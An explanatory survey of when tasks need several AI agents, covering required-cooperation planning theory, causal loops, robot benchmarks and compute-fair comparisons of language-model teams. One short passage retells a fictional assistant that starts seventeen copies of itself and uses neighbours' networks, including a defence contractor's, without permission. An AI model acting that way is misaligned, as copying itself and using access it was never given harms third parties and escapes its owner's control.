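# When a problem needs several AI agents: deciding, sharing the planning, and judging the safety of the group

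## What it means for a problem to need more than one agent

An artificial agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out. Examples include a delivery robot, a heating controller, and a language model with a web browser and access to someone's calendar. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a multi-agent system as two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. Two robot vacuum cleaners in neighbouring houses therefore don't form one. People build multi-agent systems either because no single available agent can solve the problem, or because one could but they hope several will do better. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, between using several agents to raise performance and working in a setting that has several parties from the start,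 such as one with several robots. A designer who confuses the two cases may use several agents where one would do, and each extra agent adds messages to send and read and another place for a mistake.

Computer scientists took up the question in the late 1970s. *LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces it to work by Lesser and Hewitt, at a time when many tasks were too large for any one AI program. A standard exercise was to track vehicles across a region with scattered sensors. In *The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed*, Lesser and Corkill compared network designs for this task by simulating them. The field became known as cooperative distributed problem solving. According to Durfee, Lesser and Corkill, in *Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving*, the problem solvers in such a network (the "nodes") must cooperate because none of them has enough expertise, resources and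 information for the whole problem. They also asked why, if coordination is so hard, people shouldn't build one more powerful solver instead. One of their answers was that some problems are already spread out, like the signals that distant radar stations pick up from aircraft. They also argued that cheap processors could be wired together and that small modules are easier to build and debug than one huge program, which are good reasons to prefer several agents but don't show that any problem needs them.

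Language models brought the question back. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts the older systems with agents whose behaviour comes from a model's training and is shaped by prompts, memory and tools. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) keeps the outline of the older designs, with private memory for each agent, a channel between agents and a policy that controls the whole. But a language model has no orderly store of beliefs to reason about, so the design no longer provides the guarantees that classical theory proved. The term "multi-agent system" is also used more loosely now. On the classical definition, which *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) restates, no single agent in such a system can reach the overall objective alone. Today, two copies of one program that write to the same file count as a multi-agent system, even if either copy could have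 finished the job alone.

### Agents, plans and teams

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) repeats Russell and Norvig's textbook definition of an agent, which requires only sensors and some means of acting on the environment. *Multiagent Systems* (Stone and Veloso, 2000) adds goals and knowledge of the domain. Without a goal, it would be hard to say what an agent had failed to do. A tool, such as a dishwasher, a calculator, or a camera that transmits pictures, works when an agent uses it and makes no choices of its own.

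Suppose a home has two robots, and a mug in the bedroom belongs in the dishwasher. A plan is an ordered set of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning* (Torreño, Onaindia and colleagues, 2017) describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before it can start, and its effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. To pick up the mug, a robot must be next to it with an empty gripper; afterwards, the robot holds the mug and the bedside table is clear. If one robot can go everywhere, its plan is to pick up the mug, carry it to the kitchen and load it. But if one robot is confined to the bedroom and the other to the kitchen, with a hall table that both can reach, the bedroom robot must put the mug on the table before the kitchen robot can take it and load it. The robots then need a shared plan, which is a set of actions assigned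 to different agents, with the order and conditions that make them fit together.

*MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets each of 96 simulated household tasks in two versions. In one, every agent can enter every room, so a second agent is useful but not required. In the other, each agent is confined to its own zone, so agents must hand objects to each other to finish the task. Most of the models tested could cooperate to some degree in the divided homes, though less successfully than one agent could work alone in an open home. The InternVL3.5 models did well alone but badly in pairs, so a problem may need a team that the available agents can't form.

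The delivery example comes from Torreño and colleagues. Two transport firms have one truck each and work in different areas, which meet at a storage depot. A factory in one area needs a package of raw materials from the other area. One truck brings the package to the depot, the other takes it on to the factory, and the factory makes the product. Every plan needs both trucks and the factory, so this is a case of required cooperation, in which the available agents can solve a problem together but none of them can solve it alone. If the map changed slightly so that the truck that collects the package could also reach the factory through its own area, it could make the whole delivery without the other truck, although the best plan would still hand the package over at the depot.

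A team is two or more agents, each with its own observations and decisions, whose actions affect a common result. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, use a stricter definition, in which the members must share one goal and have no private goals. Two hauliers who share a delivery and quarrel over the fee are a team in the wider sense but not in theirs. The wider sense is more useful for homes and cities, where agents often depend on each other without sharing all their goals.

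### One agent or ten

Planning theory does not settle whether a single program steering ten robots around a warehouse is one agent or ten. *Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions* (Boutilier and Brafman, 1997) uses the same language to write plans for an agent with many moving parts and for a team of agents, and the plan may look the same in both cases.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that there is no neutral answer to what counts as an agent. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. Each condition depends on a prior choice by the observer, most plainly the boundary. They borrow an example from Niels Bohr, in which a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. For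 software, *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) sets the boundary partly by what the agent alone controls. A copy of Wikipedia that only the agent can alter is part of its memory, but the public Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, is not.

The boundary around an agent is a choice, but some choices suit a given purpose better than others. For deciding whether a problem needs several agents, a useful test is whether different parts of the system make decisions separately, using separate information. If they do, there are several agents. This test is similar to a rule from Stone and Veloso, who count a group of robots as a single agent if every robot sends what it perceives to a central process and receives its actions from there.

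The warehouse program that receives all ten camera feeds and sends all ten sets of commands is one agent. If the radio link fails and each robot carries on with its own sensors and software, there are ten agents until the link returns. The same distinction applies to language models. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) defines an agent as a role description plus instructions, and in its procedure the agents take turns adding to one transcript that they all read. A "planner", a "programmer" and a "critic" in this setup have separate instructions but share all their information, so by the working test they are one agent playing three parts, and one agent with a set of skills can sometimes replace them. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes a principal agent that splits up a task among sub-agents,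 each working from its own local context. These are several agents, even if they all run on the same model.

The mathematics of team decisions gives the test some support. In Pynadath and Tambe's model, each agent has its own set of possible observations, and its policy is a rule that chooses an action based on what it has observed and what the others have told it. Without communication, finding the best set of policies is NEXP-complete, which means that the worst-case time provably grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If the agents can tell each other everything without penalty, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which is still hard but solvable in an amount of memory that grows only polynomially. Shekhar (2021) makes the same point about planning, that once every agent has the results of every observation, the team essentially faces a single-agent problem. Real channels fall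 between these two extremes. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) describes a model in which messages carry a penalty and the designer can centralise the agents at will by accepting it, so the number of agents depends partly on how much penalty the designer will accept.

The test is a poor guide to responsibility, because the law need not count agents the way planning does. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a fictional household assistant in 2030 that is asked to speed up the internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself and calls in agents built on other companies' models. If the assistant and its copies each have their own task and memory, they count as eighteen agents under the test. A court would first want to know which human was behind each action, and one owner may have to answer for all of them. Arbel and colleagues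 also want the law to pick out lasting units with coherent goals, since a penalty deters nobody if it falls on the wrong one.

### Four things that one agent may lack

When people say one agent cannot solve a problem, they may mean that it lacks an ability, cannot be in the right place, lacks information, would take too long or cost too much, or has no authority to decide for everyone concerned. These limitations call for different remedies, which do not always include adding another agent.

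The easiest case to recognise is one where an agent lacks an ability the task requires. *PARTNR* (2024), a collection of household tasks for a robot and a human partner, includes moving dirty plates to the sink, which either can do, and washing dishes, which the robot may be unable to do. If so, a partner who can wash dishes would solve the problem, and so would a dishwasher, but a second robot of the same kind would not. Similarly, a calculator would help a language model that makes mistakes in long sums more than a second copy of the model would.

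A task spread over several places may need several bodies without needing several agents. *EMOS* (2024), a system for mixed groups of robots, has wheeled and legged robots work together in multi-floor homes, on tasks that no robot can complete alone. Working on two floors at once takes two bodies, but the second body is a second agent only if it decides for itself. With a fast and reliable link, one program could steer both robots. Durfee raises the same issue with delivery robots in *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning*. A central dispatcher could make every plan and approve every change on the road, but it may still be better to let the robots revise their own plans, for instance because the channel is slow or the dispatcher is only sometimes available. If a robot cannot wait for an answer, the job needs an agent on the spot rather than a remote-controlled body.

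When information is spread out, the need for more than one agent depends on what keeps it from being brought together. Vehicle monitoring needs many sensors because no single location can sense the whole of a large area. Durfee points out that the sensors could in principle send all their raw data to one site for interpretation, but this would involve a great deal of unnecessary communication. A faster network would then solve the problem as well as more agents would. Sometimes the obstacle is secrecy, as when a firm will not show its stock levels to a supplier, and permission to see them would be enough. If neither a faster network nor permission is available, a second agent can help by interpreting its own data and passing on the conclusion, or by acting on the data directly.

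Pynadath and Tambe's classification also shows a limit to what agents can learn by sharing observations. In some problems, the members' combined observations determine the exact state of the world, although no member's observations do so alone, so pooling them supplies all the missing information. In the general case, even the combined observations leave the state uncertain. If neither household robot can see inside a closed cupboard, they can't locate the mug by talking to each other, and someone has to open the door.

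Claims about time and cost deserve the most suspicion, because a single agent may be able to achieve much of the gain that people credit to a team. Durfee's example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. If a solution takes *n* moves and each move offers *b* choices, blind search may have to examine about *b*ⁿ sequences. A single agent can reduce the work to an amount proportional to *n* by splitting the puzzle into smaller puzzles, and splitting those again. Agents that work on the pieces in parallel reduce the elapsed time further, to an amount proportional to the logarithm of *n*. If a solution of 1,024 moves is halved at each level, one agent has to solve 1,023 small problems in succession, while a group needs ten rounds and up to 512 agents at once. Dividing the problem,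 which took the work from exponential to linear, saved much more than adding agents did.

Durfee's figures also assume that the pieces are independent and that handing them out and collecting the results takes no time, but outside puzzles it does take time. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* measures the overhead of coordination as the total length of the messages plus a fixed amount for every round. Liu and colleagues gave every team in the open homes the same total of 60 steps, so a lone agent had all 60 and each of five agents had 12. Performance generally rose with the first few added agents, then levelled off and fell. A faster processor or more computation may substitute for another agent when the work is thinking, as a faster truck may when the work is hauling. A deadline, though, can make a slow agent unable to do the job at all, as when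 the factory must have its package by noon and the only truck would arrive at two. Adding a second truck helps only if some part of the journey can be done in parallel or the new truck has a quicker route.

Authority differs from the rest because neither skill nor speed can make up for its absence. Stone and Veloso imagine a tyre manufacturer that buys its lug nuts from another company. One system could run all of production, but it would need to model the internal workings of both firms, and neither firm is likely to hand over that information or control to a designer who represents the other. They conclude that when several companies are involved, each must have its own agent. They allow that two companies might come to an agreement. Such an agreement would supply the missing authority, so if all the parties consent, a coordinator (one agent that receives every user's request and acts for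 all of them) can do the job.

Stone and Veloso's hospital example is weaker for the same reason. They argue that separate agents must represent the interests of different staff for the schedule to consider those interests justly. Nurses may want short stays for patients, for example, while X-ray operators may want their machines always busy. A single scheduler could weigh both aims well, but the nurses and operators may not trust it to, and using separate agents is one way to gain their trust.

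An added agent has only the authority of whoever it acts for. Arbel and colleagues tell a story in which an assistant and seventeen copies of it improved the internet connection by routing traffic through the neighbours' networks. One of those networks belonged to a defence contractor, and three months later the FBI came to the door. The copies let the assistant do more work, but they gave it no more right to use those networks than it had at the start.

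## Checking whether a single agent could solve the problem

Someone who suspects that a job needs two robots can start by looking for a plan that uses only one. In *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) formalized the question of whether one agent is enough. One use they had in mind was helping a person who supervises several robots from a distance and sees one fail. The supervisor would like to know whether the task is impossible or the robot needs help and, if it needs help, how many more robots to send.

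The analysis counts the agents that carry out a plan, whoever made it. The 2016 version of *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, by Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, calls these "execution agents" and distinguishes them from the "planning agents" that make the plan. In the delivery example, one program could plan for both trucks, but the delivery would still need both. The check below therefore shows how many agents must act, not whether each should also make its own decisions.

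### The definition

A planning problem in this model has state variables, agents, an initial state and a goal. Each variable describes one part of the world, such as where a package is or whether a door is locked, and has a fixed list of possible values. Each agent has its own set of actions. The goal gives the values some variables must have at the end. A problem is *k*-agent solvable if some group of *k* of the available agents can reach the goal. It has required cooperation if the team can solve it but no single agent can.

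A problem is *P* = ⟨*V*, Φ, *I*, *G*⟩, where *V* is the set of variables, Φ the set of agents, *I* the initial state and *G* the goal. *P* is *k*-agent solvable if there is a group Φₖ ⊆ Φ with |Φₖ| = *k* for which ⟨*V*, Φₖ, *I*, *G*⟩ has a solution. *P* has required cooperation if it has a solution but ⟨*V*, {φ}, *I*, *G*⟩ has none for any single agent φ in Φ. The minimum team size is the smallest *k* for which *P* is *k*-agent solvable, which is three for the delivery that needs two trucks and a factory.

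Goals cannot mention the agents' own states. Otherwise, a goal such as "every robot must end the day on its own charger" would trivially require every robot.

### Why there is no quick exact test

The obvious test is to take each agent in turn and search for a plan that uses it alone. Each search is an ordinary single-agent planning problem. Such problems are PSPACE-complete, so the time needed may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

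Zhang and Kambhampati proved that no shortcut avoids this difficulty in general. Suppose a robot faces a hard puzzle that may have no solution, and a second robot joins it. The second robot's only action achieves the whole goal, but works only after the first robot has pressed a button. The first robot can press the button at the start, so the pair can always succeed. The second robot can't succeed alone, because nobody would press the button. The problem therefore requires cooperation exactly when the first robot can't solve the puzzle alone. A fast test for required cooperation would also be a fast test for whether any planning problem has a solution, so deciding whether cooperation is required is PSPACE-complete too, even when the team is known to be able to succeed. The same is true of finding the minimum team size.

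This result concerns the worst case. For a household task with a few robots and a few dozen actions, a planner may well be able to find out whether one robot is enough by trying each robot alone. For larger problems, Zhang and Kambhampati looked for the conditions that can make cooperation necessary, and these conditions lead to a check in several steps.

### Do the agents differ?

The first step is to compare the agents after replacing their names with a placeholder, so that "location of truck 1" and "location of truck 2" count as the same kind of state variable. Agents can then differ in the kinds of state variables they have, the values those variables can take, or the actions they can perform.

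Trucks that can each drive only within one city have the same kind of variable, a location, but with different possible values. If there are packages to move within each of two cities, the job needs a truck in each. Planetary rovers may differ in which variables they have, since only a rover with a camera has one for being equipped to take pictures. A mission that needs both pictures and rock analysis needs two rovers if no single rover carries the instruments for both. A truck and a plane differ in their actions, and a package going from one city to an address away from the airport in another city needs both.

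Under the 2014 definition, a team is mixed only if some agent has something that no other agent has. This would wrongly class two identical trucks and two identical planes as a uniform team, because no vehicle is the only one of its kind. Under the 2016 version, a team is mixed if some agent lacks something another agent has, so the trucks and planes count as a mixed team.

A difference between agents doesn't make cooperation necessary unless the task depends on it. If the only job is to move one package across town, the truck can do it without the plane. Agents can also differ in a problem that needs two of them for another reason. Zhang and Kambhampati describe two trucks at a place *a*, with one package to deliver to *b* and another to *c*. The roads from *a* are one-way, so a truck that delivers to *b* can't come back for the second package. One truck runs on petrol and the other on diesel,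 but the job would still need two trucks if both ran on petrol.

### Would a super agent solve it?

The next step separates these cases by imagining a super agent, a single agent with all the abilities and reach of every team member. In the logistics example it is a truck that can also fly, and in the rover example it is a rover that carries every instrument and can reach every site. If the super agent could do the job, the real agents can't do it alone because they lack equipment or access, and a better-equipped machine could replace the team. That machine may not exist, or may cost more than a second robot.

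A super agent has only one starting position, so it can't combine those of several agents. A truck that burns both petrol and diesel would be stuck at *b* like the others. When the super agent fails and the team succeeds, better equipment of the kinds the team already has won't remove the need for a second agent.

The 2016 version renames this agent the "transformer agent", since it can turn into any member of the team, but only one at a time. The paper also adds the condition that the truck-plane can change form only where a truck and a plane could meet, such as an airport. If the agents fall into separate groups with no such meeting points between them, the problem may need one transformer agent for each group.

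Zhang and colleagues also used the idea to plan faster. Suppose a package at the airport in city B must go to an address in city C. The plane is in city A, and the truck is in city C, away from the airport. Their planner, RCPLAN, first finds a plan for a truck-plane that starts at B, flies to C and drives to the address. It then adds the steps the real vehicles need, sending the plane from A to B and the truck to the airport in C, where the package moves from the plane to the truck. In one problem with six agents, the planner had to consider 9,152 possible actions instead of 54,912, a sixth as many. On problems from a 2015 planning competition, RCPLAN solved 219 and a leading rival solved 214, though RCPLAN's plans scored lower for quality. On a set of larger problems, it solved 51 against 41.

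The paper concludes that one transformer agent can solve many of the standard multi-agent planning problems. It also makes the stronger claim that most of the competition's domains need several agents only for efficiency. That doesn't follow for a fleet of ordinary trucks and planes, because the package still needs both vehicles unless a single vehicle can drive and fly.

### Identical agents and the stolen diamond

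Identical agents can need each other for reasons other than joint jobs like lifting something heavy. Zhang and Kambhampati found two such reasons, which can arise even when agents act one at a time.

One is that a single agent may be unable to get from some states to others, as with the one-way roads. The 2016 version adds the example of a robot that has every ability the task requires but not enough battery to finish it. If the robot can't recharge, a second one of the same model would help.

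The other cause is a causal loop, in which an agent can't move until something in the world changes, but has to move to change it. For example, two identical agents are in room 1 with a diamond, which they want to place in room 2. The door between the rooms is unlocked, but taking the diamond sets off a security system that locks the door. The switch that unlocks it is in room 2.

An agent working alone takes the diamond, and the door locks. It can't walk to room 2 through a locked door, and it can't reach the switch from room 1. Putting the diamond down again doesn't help, because only the switch opens the door. Nor does a visit to the switch beforehand, since the door is still unlocked at that point and will lock as soon as the agent comes back and takes the diamond. No order of moves works. With two agents, five moves are enough:

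1. The second agent walks into room 2.
2. The first agent takes the diamond, and the door locks.
3. The second agent presses the switch, and the door unlocks.
4. The first agent walks into room 2 with the diamond.
5. The first agent puts the diamond down.

A super agent would not help here, because it would combine two identical sets of abilities, so it would still be locked in like any other thief. A single agent with a remote control for the switch could solve the problem, because it could open the door from inside.

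To find such loops in larger problems, Zhang and Kambhampati draw a causal graph with a node for each variable. An arrow runs from one variable to another if some action changes the second and requires the first to keep a particular value. A plain line joins two variables if one action changes both. In the diamond problem, an agent can unlock the door only while it is at the switch, so an arrow runs from the agent's location to the lock. The agent can change rooms only while the door is unlocked, so another arrow runs from the lock to the agent's location. A causal loop is a closed path that includes at least one arrow. The path must follow the direction of each arrow but can take plain lines in either direction.

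A loop suggests that the problem may need two agents but doesn't prove it. If the switch were in room 1, the graph would contain the same loop, but one agent could take the diamond, press the switch and walk out.

### When one agent is certainly enough

Zhang and Kambhampati's main theorem says that if a team of identical agents can solve a problem, and the problem's causal graph has no loops and is traversable, then any single agent can solve it. A graph is traversable if, within each group of variables connected by plain lines, some plan leads from any state to any other, assuming that the variables with arrows into the group can take whatever values the plan needs. The diamond problem fails the theorem's conditions only because its graph has a loop. The graph is traversable, because an agent that could appear in either room at will could move the diamond and reset the lock as needed.

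The proof relies on the fact that a graph without loops can be arranged in levels, with arrows running only downwards. In a home, the robot's location might be the top level. The mug's location comes next, because the robot must be beside the mug to move it. The dishwasher's state comes below that, because the mug must be inside it before the robot starts the dishwasher. Suppose one agent can take the upper levels through any sequence of states. It can then give the upper variables the values that a plan for changing the lowest level needs, in the right order. Changing the upper variables doesn't disturb the lowest level, so the agent can afterwards set them to whatever the goal requires. Repeating the argument level by level shows that one agent can reach any combination of states, including the goal.

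If a problem fails the test, a single agent may still be able to solve it, and finding out requires searching for a single-agent plan. Zhang and Kambhampati describe their conditions as quick to check. This is true of loops and differences between agents, but deciding whether a graph is traversable can be as hard as planning itself if one group contains most of the variables.

For identical agents, they also give an upper bound on the team size:

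*k* ≤ ∏ |*D*(*v*)|, taken over all *v* in *C*.

Here *C* contains the agent's own variables, such as its location, that lie on a causal loop, plus any of its other variables that arrows from *C* lead to. |*D*(*v*)| is the number of values that *v* can take. In the diamond problem, *C* contains only the agent's location, which has two possible values. The bound is therefore two agents, which is also the true minimum.

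The bound assumes a traversable graph in which every loop passes through one of the agent's own variables. The 2014 text reverses the condition on loops, and the 2016 version corrects it. Only arrows may connect to those variables, so no action may change an agent's own state together with anything else. The agents must also be able to choose where they start. Both thieves start in room 1, but one can walk to the switch while the door is open, so this assumption causes no problem here.

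The bound comes from placing an agent at every position, so that nobody needs to move. This doesn't quite work when agents carry things. Even with one thief in each room, the first must walk through the door, because the second can't put down a diamond it isn't holding. Two agents are still enough for this problem, but the proof doesn't properly deal with carried objects. The bound may also be far too high. For a building with ten rooms, the bound would be ten, although two thieves would still be enough if the extra rooms played no part in the theft.

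A second bound doesn't require the graph to be traversable. It multiplies together the number of possible values for each of an agent's own variables. It doesn't cover the robot with the weak battery if driving uses charge, because then one action changes both the robot's location and its charge.

### Tasks that need simultaneous action

All of this assumes that actions are instantaneous and happen one after another, and that the planner knows the full state of the world. Zhang and Kambhampati note that allowing simultaneous actions can only add to the cases of required cooperation.

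*Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions* (Boutilier and Brafman, 2011) gives the standard example of simultaneous action. Two agents have to move a large set of blocks to another room. They put the blocks on a table, and each lifts one end. They must lift together to keep the table level. If one lifts first, the blocks slide off, even if the other lifts a moment later. A planner that considers one action at a time can't represent the successful plan, because every sequence of single lifts passes through a state where the table is tilted.

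One remedy is to treat every combination of the agents' actions as a single action. With ten actions each, two agents have 100 combinations and five agents have 100,000. Boutilier and Brafman instead list, for each effect of an action, the other actions that must or must not happen at the same time. Lifting one end of the table raises that end if another agent lifts the other end, and spills the blocks if nobody does. A planner can use the same description to spill the blocks on purpose once the table has reached the other room, by having only one agent lower its end. Furelos-Blanco and Jonsson (2019), in *Solving Multiagent Planning Problems with Concurrent Conditional Effects*, translated such problems into ordinary single-agent planning problems without the exponential growth in the number of actions. They proved that the translation neither loses solutions nor adds false ones. An ordinary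 planner can therefore look for a plan that uses the whole team, and then for one that uses each agent alone.

Simultaneous actions don't always require a second agent. Boutilier and Brafman point out that opening a door takes turning the knob and pushing at the same time, which one person can do. In the table example, the agents could have carried the blocks one at a time, so using the table saves effort but isn't necessary. Moving the loaded table itself does require cooperation if no single agent can hold both ends. A transformer agent would fail because it can't be at both ends at once.

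*COOP$^2$* (2026) applies similar conditions to teams of language models. Some tasks require agents to act at the same moment, be in particular places together, or have certain tools. Splitting up and reading a long document requires a minimum combined context length, the total amount of text that the models can take in at once. This requirement is weaker evidence that a task needs several agents, because one agent could read the document in parts and keep notes, and the members of a team don't have the whole text in view either.

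### Testing for required cooperation with robots

Researchers can use a simulator to test directly whether one agent could solve the problem. For *MAWAM*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built seven tasks for pairs of robots with one or two arms each, then planned every task again for one robot with the same goal. They kept a task only if the pair succeeded and each robot alone failed, which excludes jobs like clearing a table, where a second robot only saves time. The result can depend on small details. In one task, a single-armed robot holds a cabinet door open while a two-armed robot puts a pot inside. If the door's spring is too weak, one robot can do everything, and the software that builds the tasks has to redesign the scene.

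To find out what the lone robot lacks, Tang and colleagues give it its partner's advantages in stages. First it receives what the partner's cameras can see. If it still fails, it may also move its base anywhere either robot could work from, and finally it gets the partner's arms and lifting capacity as well. The first addition that makes the task possible shows what was missing. A separate test checks how closely the robots' timing must match. If one robot can finish its part and withdraw before the other begins, the task needs only the right order. If one robot can hold its position for as long as the other takes, their actions must overlap but need not be precisely timed. If a short delay ruins the result, the two must move together.

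The table shows the success rates in this test for two ways of controlling the robots, over 100 trials of each task. In the first, each robot runs its own copy of the model LingBot-VA and uses only its own cameras. In the second, Tang and colleagues' model, MAWAM, predicts what all the cameras will show next and chooses both robots' actions from that prediction.

| Task | What one robot lacks | Timing | Separate controllers | Joint model |
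|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bowl across a table | Reach | In order | 5% | 66% |
| Find the one colour both robots have | Information | In order | 11% | 63% |
| Hold a box while the other scans it | Reach | Overlapping | 82% | 95% |
| Hold a door while the other places a pot | Arms | Overlapping | 81% | 88% |
| Carry a tray without toppling blocks | Arms | Together | 47% | 93% |
| Tilt a tray to pour food into a bag | Arms | Together | 41% | 91% |
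| Pour balls into a moving cup | Arms | Together | 97% | 83% |

All seven tasks need two robots, but some don't need a joint controller. Separate controllers did nearly as well as the joint model on the cabinet door task, and better on the pouring and catching task, even though it needs close timing.

These tests are weaker than the formal definition, because a failed attempt in simulation shows only that one planner didn't find a single-agent plan, while required cooperation means that no such plan exists. The formula in *MAWAM*'s written definition also requires that a single robot with everyone's combined abilities could do the job. This would oddly rule out the diamond problem, since two identical thieves combined are no more capable than one. The test that Tang and colleagues actually run would include it, because that test requires the team to succeed and every robot to fail alone.

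*DeCoNav-Act* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets 500 tasks for mobile robots in simulated homes. Of these, 150 use different kinds of robots. In one kind of task, a tall robot that can reach high shelves leaves an object on a handoff surface, and a small robot takes it down an aisle too narrow for the tall one. Wu and colleagues used a planner with full knowledge of the scene to confirm that each of the 150 tasks needs the robots' combined abilities, given a fixed set of skills. The other 350 tasks use two identical robots, and were kept because a model predicted that the pair would finish sooner than either robot alone. A success rate over all 500 would therefore mix tasks that require cooperation with tasks that two robots merely do faster.

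The planner completed every task, so all of them can be solved, but current agents rarely succeed. On 100 of the easier tasks, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna completed none, and the best system completed one with GPT-6.1-sol. Most attempts failed before any handoff, while a robot was still driving to an object or trying to grasp it. In a second test, where trials began just before a handoff, the best system with GPT-6.1-sol succeeded in 4.1% of trials, and in 33.7% when it was also told where the objects were, how to grasp them and which way to drive. Much of the failure therefore came from weakness in skills that a robot working alone would also need, although most handoffs still failed with that help.

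A high score can be just as hard to interpret when one agent could have done the job alone. Biswas, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, studied a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which either player can make and serve the soup alone, though passing onions across a counter is faster. They paired four kinds of trained agent with a simulated human player and counted the actions that either set up an action by the partner or made use of one. These made up between 12% and 28% of all actions. The fastest pair wasn't the most cooperative. Its trained agent set up about one action for the simulated human for every six times it used something the simulated human had set up. The simulated human was therefore doing most of the helping, which the score for delivering soup didn't show.

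## Measuring whether a team does better than one agent

When one agent could do a job alone, a team is worth using only if it does the job better, faster or more cheaply. This is hard to measure because a team of language models usually uses far more computation than a single model, and a single model also does better with more time to think or another try. If five agents score higher than one agent that answered once, the gain may come from cooperation or from the extra computation.

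### What a fair comparison holds constant

A fair comparison gives every arrangement the same model, tools, task instructions and compute budget. The compute budget is the total computation allowed for a task, usually counted in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads or writes. At least three arrangements should work under these conditions:

- one agent with the whole budget
- several agents that split the budget and work separately, with a simple rule such as a vote to combine their answers
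- the same number of agents working as a team and exchanging messages

If the separate agents beat the lone agent, parallel attempts helped. Cooperation helped only if the team also beats the separate agents.

"The same budget" can mean several things. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a proposed standard for comparing a team with one agent, lists six resources to record: thinking tokens (those a model spends on reasoning before it answers), total tokens, money, time, independent attempts, and calls to outside tools or checkers. No experiment can hold all six equal. For example, ten agents working in parallel may finish in a tenth of the time if they use the same total number of tokens as one agent, but they can use ten times the tokens if they get the same amount of time. Researchers should choose which resources to match before they see the results.

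A comparison with unequal resources can still show that a team has no advantage, if a lone agent does at least as well while using no more of the chosen resources. But if a team beats an agent that used half as many tokens, the result shows little, because the agent might have caught up with an equal number. *PACE* counts a team's gain only when the baseline used at least as much as the team.

### Separating extra attempts from cooperation

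Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of puzzle 20% of the time, and eleven such agents try independently. The chance that all of them fail is 0.8¹¹, or about 9%, so at least one finds the right answer about 91% of the time. If a checker can recognise a right answer, as a test program can for some software, the group succeeds at that same rate.

Without a checker, the group has to choose among its answers. A strict majority is right only if six or more agents are right, which has a probability of

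∑ C(11, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹¹⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.012.

The majority is therefore right in 1.2% of cases, far less often than one agent. Choosing the most common answer works better when the wrong answers differ from each other. If no two wrong answers match, the right answer wins whenever at least two agents find it, which happens in 68% of cases. Voting also works better with stronger agents. If each were right 60% of the time, a strict majority would be right 75% of the time.

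The eleven agents never exchange a message, so none of these gains comes from cooperation. One agent that made eleven fresh attempts would do as well with the same number of tokens. A team that scored 80% on these puzzles would beat a single attempt, which scores 20%, but would still do worse than eleven separate attempts with a checker.

The calculation assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent, which is unlikely for copies of one model. If all eleven copies gave the same answer on half of the puzzles and answered independently on the other half, success with a checker would fall from 91% to 56%. Giving the same answer in this way is an example of correlated behaviour, in which many agents make the same choice or mistake because they share a model, instructions or information.

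Results from Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, show how much the baseline matters. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, one attempt scored 67.0% and a debate among five agents scored 71.5%. A simple vote on the answers the same five agents gave before debating scored 74.7% and took less computation than the debate.

Even five votes are a cheap baseline for a debate, because the agents answer several times and read each other's messages. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and each reads the others' latest answers in every round after the first, the debate uses as many tokens as

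*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate attempts. Here *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt, with the question making up the rest. With five agents, three rounds, and answers as long as the question, *k* is 35. A fair test would therefore compare the debate with a vote among 35 separate attempts.

### Teams and single agents on six benchmarks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison so far in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (revised in 2026; the journal version is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*). They tested five architectures: a single agent, separate agents that never communicate, a team directed by a lead agent, a peer-to-peer team whose members debate, and a hybrid with both a lead agent and direct messages between members.

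The researchers ran each architecture with up to nine models on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro from Google, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic. Newer models have superseded all nine. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with separate agents or a lead agent.

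| Benchmark | Single agent | Separate agents | Team with a lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

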